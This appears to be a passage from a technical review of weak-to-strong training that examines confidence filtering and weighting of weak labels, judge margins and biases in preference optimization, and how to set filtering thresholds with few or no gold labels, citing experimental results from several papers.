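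*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on a user's own device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% whether its answers were right or wrong, and it was barely better than chance at telling the two apart (AUC of 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on school mathematics). Agreement among the model's answers over five attempts was the only signal that worked well on both tasks.

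Even within one model, the relationship between confidence and correctness can reverse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness. In one case, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on. Developers therefore need to retest a confidence score after changing how the supervisor answers.

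### Telling the two situations apart

No amount of unlabelled data can fully settle whether the supervisors are confidently wrong. Li and Cai observe that if the truth shifts by some amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the opposite amount, their answers stay the same. Disagreements between supervisors therefore show how their errors differ, but not the error they share.

They construct two situations with identical unlabelled data. In one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. Without gold labels, any method of telling the two situations apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. In their linear setting, the number of gold labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation,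 so a small number may be enough.

A gold audit can separate supervisors A and B quite cheaply. If a developer checks 50 of the kept labels and 50 of the dropped ones, the expected results are:

| | Wrong among 50 kept | Wrong among 50 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Supervisor B | 11.2 | 8.8 |

The kept labels are clearly better than the dropped ones for A but no better for B, where about 10 of the 11 errors among the kept labels would be on the same kind of question. A developer who read those errors would see the pattern even without having thought of that group beforehand.

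Rarer problems require an audit by subgroup. If the problem questions made up only 1% of the kept labels, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time. Checking five labels from each kind of question would expose any kind that the supervisor always got wrong, but the developer would have to define the kinds first. Five labels are also too few to reliably tell a kind with 40% accurate labels from one with 60%, and a student with plenty of data would learn the right answer only in the second case.

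The audit also depends on the gold labels being right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and with high confidence, although for one Claude model the excess could have been luck. On one question, every model chose D but the official answer was B. The models might share a misconception, or the official answer might be wrong. When the auditor is a person who knows less than the student, this ambiguity could arise on many of the questions that matter most.

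## Should AI-judge preference labels be filtered by margin?

A small model can supply weak labels for preference pairs by judging which of two responses to a prompt is better. The margin, the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, serves as a confidence score. Students trained mostly on large-margin pairs have often done better than students trained on all pairs equally. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, and a judge that favours long answers can give large margins to wrong labels.

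### From scores to weights

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns a judge's scores into probabilities. If one response scores higher than the other by a margin of $m$, the probability that it is the better one is

$$\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

A developer trains a judge by adjusting its scores to make the choices in a set of human comparisons as probable as possible.

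The student can learn from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the student writes response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the same probability before this stage of training. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d),\qquad d=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right].$$

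Here $d$ is the student's own margin. It starts at zero and grows as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the student moves from its starting point.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply each pair's loss by

$$w=2\,(\sigma(m)-0.5),$$

which is zero for a tie and approaches one as the judge's margin grows. Suppose the judge scores two responses 2.1 and 0.1. The margin is 2.0, the probability 0.88 and the weight 0.76. If another pair scores 1.3 and 1.1, the margin is 0.2, the probability 0.55 and the weight 0.10. Ordinary DPO would push the student equally hard on both pairs at the start of training. With the weights, the clear case pushes 7.6 times as hard as the close one.

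Yang, Shen and colleagues tried this same weight on reward models. It is ideal for random errors only if the judge is calibrated.

### Confidence-weighted preference optimization

Afzali and colleagues call their method confidence-weighted preference optimization. They tested it mainly on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, half about helpful replies and half about harmless ones. The human labels serve as gold labels. A judge, either OPT with 125 million parameters or Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, is trained on 30% of these labels and then labels the remaining pairs. The student is first trained to imitate the preferred responses, then trained with weighted DPO. Its score is the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores its answer after DPO higher than its answer before DPO.

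The table compares weighting with keeping only the pairs on which the judge was most confident. The students are OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Data and student | Top 30% | Top 40% | Top 50% | Top 75% | All pairs | All pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, OPT | 72.3 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| Helpful, OPT | 70.1 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 72.7 |
| Both, OPT | 67.7 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
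| Harmless, Qwen | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| Helpful, Qwen | 58.7 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 70.8 |
| Both, Qwen | 71.3 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Mean | 68.5 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 72.3 |

Stricter filters mostly did better, down to keeping 30% of the pairs. Afzali and colleagues say the best cut-off is 30% for each half of the data and 40% for the combined set, and that a developer couldn't know this in advance. Those cut-offs were best for the OPT student, but for Qwen, 40% was better on the helpful half and 30% on the combined set. These differences are only 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the scores in the second row fall from 70.1 to 66.3 and then rise to 68.0, so the exact best cut-off may be due to noise.

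Weighting beat both of the strictest filters in every row. Its lead over the top-30% filter averages 3.8 points, but more than half of that comes from Qwen on the helpful data. In the other five rows, the lead averages 2.1 points.

The Qwen average fell from 72.7 to 69.4 when pairs were weighted by the plain probability $\sigma(m)$, which gives even a tie half the full weight, and from 72.7 to 68.4 when they were weighted by the margin, capped at one.

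Afzali and colleagues also compared weighting with DPO trained on all the human labels, including the 30% used to train the judge. Weighting scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, two of them on summaries of Reddit posts. The exception was OPT on the combined HH-RLHF data, where human labels scored 71.9 and weighting 69.9.

The paper's boldest claim is that weighting with only 20% of the human labels beats using all of them, by 70.3 to 69.7. Even if the score covered all 3,805 test prompts, its standard error would be about 0.7 points, so the difference is too small to show that weighting is better. The 69.7 matches the average of OPT's separate scores on the two halves of the data (69.2 and 70.2), but the paper reports 71.9 and 72.7 for all human labels on the combined data. If 70.3 is a score on the combined data, using all the human labels was better.

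### Are the comparisons fair?

The paper reports two very different scores for what appears to be the same baseline, a student trained on human labels for the 70% of pairs that the judge labels in the other runs. The scores for the filtered students come from one set of results and those for the weighted students from the other.

| Student, combined data | Human labels, filter results | Top 30% | Human labels, weighting results | Weighted |
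|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 64.4 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 75.2 |

The filter gained 3.3 and 9.5 points over its own baseline, while weighting lost 1.6 and gained 4.1 relative to its own. If a difference in setup raised all the scores in the second set, filtering may be the better method on this data. A fair test would rerun both methods from the same starting model.

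The scores are also hard to compare because students with human labels and students with judge labels start from different models. Each student first imitates the responses that its own labels prefer, and its score then counts wins over that starting model. A student with a poor start can therefore win more often than a better student that had less room to improve. Afzali and colleagues note this effect when they compare students of different sizes. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B students directly, and the reward model preferred the weighted student's answers to the human-label student's more than half the time on all four datasets. This direct comparison is better evidence for the method than the scores in the tables.

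Each result comes from a single training run. The paper's standard deviations come from splitting the test prompts into three groups, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. Every student made five passes through its data, so the strictest filter also cut the number of updates by 70%. Shorter training may have helped by itself, and the sweep has no student trained on a random 30% of the pairs to test this.

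The naive baseline in most of the paper's other tables uses a different judge, trained with DPO. On the combined data, this judge agreed with people on about 52% of pairs, compared with about 63% to 64% for the Bradley–Terry judge. The weighted students beat this baseline by about 3.4 points on average across three losses and students of 13 and 14 billion parameters, but this lead combines the effects of weighting and a better judge.

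The baseline's results are also strange. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 with labels that matched people's choices 52.6% of the time, and 71.1 with the human labels. If the human labels were correct and the errors were random, the first set would carry about 0.3% as much signal as the human labels. Either the score hardly depends on label accuracy, or the judge and the reward model share preferences that people don't.

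The judge also shows signs of overconfidence. The paper prints four pairs on which the judge confidently disagreed with a person, including two with weights of 0.9995 and 0.9999. A calibrated judge would be wrong about once in 20,000 pairs at a weight of 0.9999. In the pair with that weight, both responses are to someone who wants to avoid paying taxes, and neither makes much sense. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee that one response is clearly better.

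### Judges err mostly on close calls

The experiments build on *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024), which used an OPT-125M judge without weighting. The judge's labels matched human choices on only 60.6% of pairs, yet students trained on them did about as well as, or slightly better than, students trained on human labels. Larger judges, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4, gave similar results.

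Tao and Li then split the judge's labels by whether they matched the human labels and trained an OPT-1.3B student on each part. They measured gains as the increase in a reward model's score over the pretrained student.

| Pairs used | Labels matching the human choice | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only those that match | 100% | 2.56 |
| Only those that contradict it | 0% | 1.79 |

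Filtering out every label that disagreed with people did not help, and training only on those labels still gave more than two thirds of the gain. Some of this probably comes from the first stage, in which the student imitates the chosen responses, because either response in a pair may be good enough to teach a pretrained model how an assistant replies.

The disagreements were also mostly about similar responses. Where the judge and the person agreed, the reward model scored the chosen response 2.27 points above the rejected one. Where they disagreed, it scored the judge's choice only 0.36 points lower on average, and higher in 44.3% of cases. GPT-4 was also less consistent on these pairs. Over ten attempts, it made its more frequent choice 66% of the time on average, compared with 84% where the judge and the person agreed.

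If a judge errs mostly on close calls, a margin filter can remove many of its errors, but those errors do little harm. The benefit of filtering would then have to come mostly from another source, such as large-margin pairs being more useful to the student.

Wrong labels on close calls are also hard to identify individually. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that if a pair has true margin $d$ and its label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best test for a reversal based on that one label is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This error rate is 12% at a margin of 2 and 45% at a margin of 0.2.

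Their own method ignores the judge's scores and uses the student's margin. Labels that match the margin keep their full weight, and labels that strongly contradict it lose weight or are reversed. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as the flips increased, and it beat ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. But like small-loss selection, it can't catch errors the student has already learned.

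### Do large margins make better training pairs?

Most experiments favour pairs with a fairly large margin between the judge's scores, but not the largest possible. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and built pairs from different parts of the score range. Pairs with small margins performed poorly. The best pairs usually combined a response two standard deviations above the mean score with one two standard deviations below it. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with conventionally chosen pairs.

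One possible reason is that extreme margins require terrible rejected responses, which the student would rarely write. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum margin from one rating point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The average rating of the preferred responses stayed around 5.9, while the average for the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92. The researchers didn't measure whether the student learns less from such pairs, and their sweep didn't include an unfiltered run.

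Researchers disagree more about the student's own margin. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier work recommends both large judge margins and small student margins, and that the two rules often conflict. A pair with a large judge margin may be one that the student already gets right, so it has little left to learn from it. They therefore rank pairs by

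$$|m_{\text{judge}}|-|m_{\text{student}}|.$$

Compared with keeping a random 40% of the pairs, keeping 40% by this ranking raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.5 points on one model and 6.2 on another. The ranking also beat selection by either margin alone.

The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model prefers a wrong answer by 6.2, while the student prefers the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the student's margin for the labelled winner is −5.5 and the pair scores 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With absolute values, the pair scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. The method therefore avoids pairs on which both models are confident, whether or not they agree.

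Other papers disagree on whether to favor pairs with small or large margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that training on pairs with a small student margin beat training on either the full dataset or large-margin pairs. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) instead derives that training is faster on pairs where both margins are large and agree. *Less is More* (2025) also ranks a pair lower if any source gives it a small margin, because margins from different sources often disagree.

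The conflict may arise partly because the researchers measure the student's margin at different times. Huang and colleagues measure it before preference training, when a small margin can mean that the student hasn't learned the preference yet. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure it after training similar models on other pairs from the same dataset. A pair that still has a high loss then may be too difficult to learn.

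To rank preference pairs by difficulty, Gao and colleagues split the data in half, trained a model on each half, used it to score the other half, and repeated this three times. Training on only the easier half raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs, and the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion one. A 3-billion-parameter model's ranking also helped a 7-billion one, but slightly less than the larger model's own ranking did. This suggests that the pairs a weak judge finds hard are only a rough guide to the pairs the student finds hard.

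They argue that the hard pairs are not mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. This rules out the possibility that those labels are mostly wrong, but the pairs could still be close calls, since a label that is no better than a coin toss is just as uninformative after reversal.

### How a wrong label gets a large margin

A judge's margin reflects everything that affects its choice, including the order and length of the responses. Suppose one response is slightly better, and an unbiased judge would favour it by a margin of 0.5. The table shows the margin in its favour from judges with different biases.

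| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds 2 to the second response | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Adds 2 to the longer response, which is the worse one | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A margin of −1.5 gives the wrong label a weight of 0.64, while an unbiased judge would have given the right label a weight of only 0.24. Swapping the order of the responses reveals the position bias because the verdict changes, and averaging the two margins removes it. Swapping doesn't affect the length bias, so the judge chooses the same wrong label in both orders.

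Position bias can be large, and its direction is hard to predict. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on a summarisation benchmark and examined the cases where a judge's choice depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second response both times in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second in 273 of 329. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias with one fixed adjustment per model. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the order of the responses changed one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on a benchmark by 46.2 points.

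The bias is sometimes mild. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), position had only slight effects on the judges, and the longer response won just 53.7% of comparisons. But according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. It can therefore produce confident labels for close comparisons, which should have small margins.

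*SCOPE* (2026) uses the swap to decide when a judge should abstain. It averages the probabilities from the two orders and drops the pair if the entropy of the average is too high. The position-biased judge in the table gives the better response probabilities of 0.18 and 0.92, which average 0.55, so the pair would probably be dropped. SCOPE uses labelled data to set the threshold so that the error rate on the remaining pairs stays below a chosen limit.

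Judges that score each response separately, like the main one used by Afzali and colleagues, have no position bias. When the researchers tried a judge that reads both responses together, the Qwen2.5-7B student's score on the combined data fell from 75.2 to 71.6. They suggest this may be partly because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped.

Length bias is harder to remove than position bias. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the response that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The judges were right 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both response orders lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had partly masked the length bias. On seven other benchmarks, averaging improved accuracy.

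The judges' margins did not help decide when to abstain on the adversarial benchmark. The margin scored 0.431 at predicting which verdicts were right, where 0.5 is chance, so a stricter threshold would tend to keep the wrong labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with DPO on one judge's verdicts. It picked the better response in 46.3% of test pairs, compared with 78.7% when trained on labels from a probe of the judge's internal activations and 82.5% when trained on gold labels. The probe itself needs gold labels for training, and it had almost no advantage on benchmarks where length predicts little.

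A length bias can also affect the evaluation. Afzali and colleagues present one summary of a Reddit post as an example of improvement, although it is about as long as the post. The student's summary before DPO was a third shorter and covered mostly the same points.

Margins also become unreliable when the judge labels responses unlike those it trained on. In most of these experiments, the responses were similar, but Afzali and colleagues also had a Qwen2.5-3B student write new pairs during training for the judge to label. The student scored 55.1 on HH-RLHF with confidence weighting and 56.3 without it, compared with 85.3 when a public reward model of about the same size as the judge supplied the labels. The researchers attribute the low scores to the difference between the student's responses and those the judge had learned from, and confidence weighting did not correct for it.

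## How much of the gain survives when no gold labels set the threshold?

Most of the gains in earlier sections depended on gold labels outside the training set. Researchers typically train students at several thresholds, score each against gold labels and report the best one. They can also use gold labels to decide when to stop training. A trained scorer needs gold labels to learn which weak labels are right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used them to set the size of the training set. A developer whose task has no gold labels can do none of this, and so may get only part of each reported gain.

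Researchers can use many gold labels just to choose settings. WRENCH, a common benchmark for learning from weak labels, reserves 10% of its data as a gold-labelled validation set for this purpose. Sam and Kolter (2022) point out in *Losses over Labels* that a set this size is often enough to train a model directly.

### Choosing settings with weak labels

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how much methods for noisy labels depend on gold validation data. They used eight English datasets from WRENCH, with tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. Most of the weak labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matching. The student was RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. They compared naive training with four more elaborate methods, including L2R, which weights each example to improve the student's validation performance, and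 COSINE, in which the student repeatedly trains on its own confident predictions.

The researchers chose each method's settings, including when to stop training, with gold validation labels, with weak validation labels, or at random. With gold validation labels, the students from all five methods beat the weak labels they trained on. With weak validation labels, the students barely beat those labels and did no better than students trained with random settings.

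Validating on weak labels favors students that copy their supervisor. Suppose 80% of the weak labels on yes-or-no questions are correct. A student that copies every label has 100% agreement with them and is 80% accurate. A student that is 90% accurate, with errors unrelated to the supervisor's, agrees with only 74% of the labels, so a developer who picks the student with the higher agreement gets the worse one. Agreement is a good guide only when the students copy the supervisor's errors to a similar degree. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, early stopping on held-out weak labels added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 for early stopping on gold labels.

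Zhu and colleagues' results may be too pessimistic for strong students, because a keyword rule is easy to copy and they did not test weak labels from language models. Burns and colleagues' naive students usually beat their supervisors without gold labels to set the stopping point. Pretraining also helped in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 or 10 million words fitted the weak labels faster than the gold ones. The fully pretrained model matched the gold labels better early in training but later moved towards the weak ones, so the stopping point still mattered.

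### Should the gold labels go into training instead?

A developer who has gold labels for choosing settings could also train on them. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the full validation sets beat the weak-label methods in almost every case. Some of these sets contain thousands of examples, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller sets.

COSINE still beat LoRA fine-tuning on gold labels when there were about five or fewer gold labels per class. With ten per class, fine-tuning beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets. On the two datasets about relations between words, fine-tuning caught up at 10 to 20 per class. For finding names, it needed 50 gold-labelled sentences to catch up on one dataset and 400 on the other, where COSINE had about 115,000 weakly labelled sentences. Fine-tuning used fixed settings and always ran for 6,000 steps, so it needed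 no further gold labels for validation.

Zhu and colleagues also got good results by training students on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones. When all three methods got this second phase, naive training matched or beat L2R and COSINE on every dataset. But with 50 gold labels per class, or 500 sentences for named-entity recognition, starting from weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on gold labels alone.

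In the second phase, gold labels were most useful when about half of them contradicted the weak labels, and performance fell substantially when more than 70% agreed. If the weak labels are 80% accurate, a random sample would agree with the gold labels about 80% of the time, which is too often. A developer might therefore do better to check the low-confidence weak labels that a filter would otherwise discard.

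Training directly on the gold labels is a strong alternative here because a pretrained language model can learn these tasks from a few examples. Sam and Kolter instead used students whose only input was which words a text contained. On a dataset of spam comments, their weak-label method beat a student trained on up to 100 gold validation labels per class.

### The cut statistic: choosing a cut-off with 100 gold labels

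In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) found that a filter can keep its full benefit when its cut-off is chosen using only 100 gold labels. They measured confidence with the cut statistic, an older heuristic for finding mislabelled examples, which they combined with the internal representations of pretrained models.

The method links each example to its 20 nearest neighbours in the representation. A link between examples $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$ of one divided by one plus their distance, so closer neighbours count more. If $\tilde y_i$ is the weak label and $p_i$ is that label's share of the pool, the score is

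$$Z_i=\frac{J_i-(1-p_i)\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j w_{ij}^2}},\qquad J_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_i\ne\tilde y_j].$$

$J_i$ adds up the links to neighbours with a different label. The score compares this total with the total expected if labels were assigned at random, and the filter keeps the examples with the lowest scores.

If all 20 links have the same weight and two classes are equally common, a label that two neighbours contradict scores −3.6 and one that nine contradict scores −0.4. If the classes are unbalanced, the comparison with chance strongly favours the rare one. A label that nine neighbours contradict scores −6.7 in a class that makes up 10% of the pool, while a label with no contradictions scores only −1.5 in a class that makes up 90%. A single cut-off could therefore remove much of the common class. Ranking each class separately would prevent this, but Lang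 and colleagues used one ranking for simplicity.

The experiments covered seven WRENCH datasets, five ways of combining the rules into one label, and two student models, for 70 combinations in total. For each combination, the full gold validation set determined what share of the labels to keep, in steps of 10%. Filtering beat training on all the labels in 61 of the 70 cases, with an average gain of 3.65 points. Keeping all the labels was one of the options, so the filter could lose only if the validation and test sets favoured different choices.

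They then repeated the test with 100 gold labels, combining the rules by majority vote. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Student | Gold validation labels | All weak labels | Chosen share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full set | 79.5 | 82.1 | 2.7 |
| BERT | 100 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa | Full set | 81.3 | 84.3 | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa | 100 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 3.1 |

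The gain from filtering was as large with 100 gold labels as with the full set. Accuracy was up to one percentage point lower overall, mainly because the same 100 labels were also used to choose the student checkpoint.

One hundred gold labels were enough here because the choice mattered a lot on some datasets and hardly at all on others. With that many labels, three of the seven datasets provided more than 90% of the total gain, at 3 to 9 points each. One hundred labels are too few to measure small differences. If exactly one of two students is right on 10% of the questions, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points.

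Lang and colleagues didn't compare the filter with a student trained on the 100 gold labels. On these datasets, 100 labels is between 10 and 50 per class, the range in which Zhu and colleagues found that direct fine-tuning usually matches COSINE. So even if 100 gold labels are enough to set the cut-off, they may be more useful as training data.

### How much does a poor threshold cost?

A suboptimal threshold can still keep most of the gain. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a sweep on GSM8K with Llama 3 models in which the four thresholds from 50% to 80% gained between 3.79 and 5.08 points over naive training. A developer who picked the worst of the four would keep about 75% of the best gain, and one who picked among them at random would keep 92% on average.

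This estimate covers a sensible range of thresholds on one task. Over the same range, the worst threshold keeps 77% of the full sweep's best gain for DeepSeek on GSM8K, but only 39% for Llama 3 on MATH. For DeepSeek on MATH, the student trained with the worst threshold scores 1.8 points below naive training.

Tuning the threshold on a similar task isn't reliable either. A developer who had tuned on GSM8K would have chosen 70% for both pairs of models, which slightly hurts DeepSeek on MATH. In a third round of training with DeepSeek, in which the student relabelled more of the discarded questions, the best threshold was 100% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH. Shi and colleagues say that good thresholds vary significantly between tasks and datasets, and leave automatic selection to future work.

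### Rules that need no gold labels

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share of the labels. Guo and Yang always cut at the median, and their matched filter gained an average of 0.9 points outside the ETHICS dataset. Lang and colleagues got their best median gain, 1.7 points, by keeping 60% of the labels. They found that share by comparing results scored with gold labels on the same datasets, so the gain on a new task would probably be smaller.

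The share of weak labels to keep depends on how accurate the pool is. If the labels are 95% accurate with random errors, then by the earlier signal calculation even a perfect filter must keep 81% of them to match naive training, so keeping 60% would do harm. If they are 70% accurate, a perfect filter could match naive training by keeping only 16%. Zhu and colleagues note that knowing the error rate in advance can help a developer choose settings without a validation set. A rough estimate may be enough, since 50 gold labels can distinguish a pool that is 70% accurate from one that is 95% accurate.

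Another option is to weight the labels by confidence, without a cut-off. This did well on preference pairs, although the comparison may have been unfair to filtering. Weighting needs calibrated confidence instead of a good threshold, and detecting a supervisor that makes errors with high confidence still requires gold labels.

### Setting a threshold with a limit on label errors

A developer who has some gold labels for the new task can use them to limit the share of wrong labels in the training set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a rule for this. The developer chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and scores a gold-labelled calibration sample. For each threshold $\theta$, let $n(\theta)$ be the number of calibration labels that pass and $\hat r(\theta)$ the share of those that are wrong. The observed share may be low by luck, so the rule adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which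 limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average:

$$U(\theta)=\hat r(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}.$$

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most $U(\theta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rule picks the loosest threshold for which $U(\theta)\le\alpha$.

On chess, with 3,000 calibration puzzles, a maximum error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, the rule chose a threshold of 0.895. This kept 16.1% of the pool, and the error rate among the kept labels was below 10%. About 474 calibration puzzles passed the threshold, which gives a margin of 4.9 percentage points, so the observed error rate among them can't have been more than about 5.1%.

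The margin makes the rule expensive. Suppose a developer observes an error rate of 5% and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%. The margin must then be no more than 0.05, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{2\times0.05^2}\approx 600$$

calibration labels above the threshold. If 16% of labels pass, the whole sample needs about 3,750.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds.

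| Thresholds tried | Kept calibration labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,520 |
| 3,000 | 2,200 |

In the chess test, each of the 3,000 calibration scores was a possible threshold. With the correction, the lowest bound was 15.1%, so none would have passed. The reported threshold comes from the uncorrected rule, which has a weaker guarantee.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest either testing fewer thresholds, such as 100, or choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration sample and checking it on the rest. Testing 100 would not have been enough here, because it shrinks each margin by only 18%, and the lowest bound would still be above 12%.

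A tighter bound would help more, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variance of a 50% error rate and the observed rate is much lower. Under an exact binomial test, six errors among 120 kept labels are enough to show that a single threshold's error rate is below 10%, since a true rate of 10% would produce six or fewer errors only 3.8% of the time. The chosen chess threshold had at most about 24 errors among 474 labels, so it would pass this test at 90% confidence even after a correction for 100 thresholds.

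The rule works with any confidence score, and if the score ranks labels badly, usually no threshold passes. But the rule limits the error rate of the labels, not of the student. The strictest acceptable error rate isn't necessarily the best for training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a student trained on the labels this rule selected.

In chess, too, gold labels are more useful for calibration than for training. Even after training on 5,000 gold-labelled puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved only 4.0% of the test puzzles, so training on 3,000 would have helped very little. However, the scorer that ranks the labels needed a large gold-labelled set of its own.

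### What unlabelled data can't settle

Without any gold labels, some choices are impossible to make reliably. Li and Cai proved this for the choice of which supervisors to trust, using the two indistinguishable situations mentioned earlier. In their example, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are three unrelated features that are each +1 or −1, and the student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisors answer

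$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v,$$

and the truth is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or $-\tfrac12u-v$. The inputs, the supervisors' answers and the students trained on them are the same in both situations. Only the truth differs. The table shows average squared errors.

| | Truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
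| Student of both, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of both, best weights | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Student trained on gold labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best weight for supervisor 1 is 5/8 in the first situation and 3/8 in the second. Without gold labels, no method can guarantee an expected error less than 0.25 above the best achievable in both situations, and equal weights keep the gap to exactly 0.25. Lacking gold labels therefore adds little error here if the developer averages the supervisors, but a lot if the developer relies only on the wrong one.

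A few gold labels are enough to choose good weights in this example. Li and Cai prove an upper limit on the expected extra error that is inversely proportional to the number of gold labels. With 100 noise-free gold labels, the limit is 0.0225, less than a tenth of the extra error from using equal weights. The limit grows at most in proportion to the number of supervisors minus one. But a random gold sample can miss rare kinds of input, and the developer then learns nothing about the supervisors' errors on them.

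The proof assumes squared error and a linear learning rule that is the same for every supervisor's labels, and all the experiments are synthetic. The proof concerns weights for whole supervisors, so it doesn't directly cover a confidence threshold for one supervisor's labels. But setting a threshold raises a similar problem, because the same labels and confidence scores can occur whether the confident labels are right or wrong.

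### Methods that AI agents found using gold scores

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a Qwen1.5-0.5B supervisor and a Qwen3-4B student. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Several of the agents' methods select, weight or correct the weak labels.

| Method | What it does with doubtful labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
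| Probe agreement and evolutionary search | Samples them less often if a probe of the student's activations disagrees | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Replaces them with probabilities that also reflect the student's own view | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Drops the lowest-scoring half | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Leaves them out of the first phase of training, then trains on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Moves them towards 50–50 if the student's loss on them hardly falls | 0.62 |

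The best hand-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23. Overlap density resembles the cut statistic, since part of its score is how many of an example's neighbours share its label. It also ranks labels with a confidence of about 0.89 above the most confident ones, because those may reflect shortcuts. But these methods include other components. The one that reached 0.93 averages the predictions of 16 students, so we can't tell from its PGR how much the weighting contributed.

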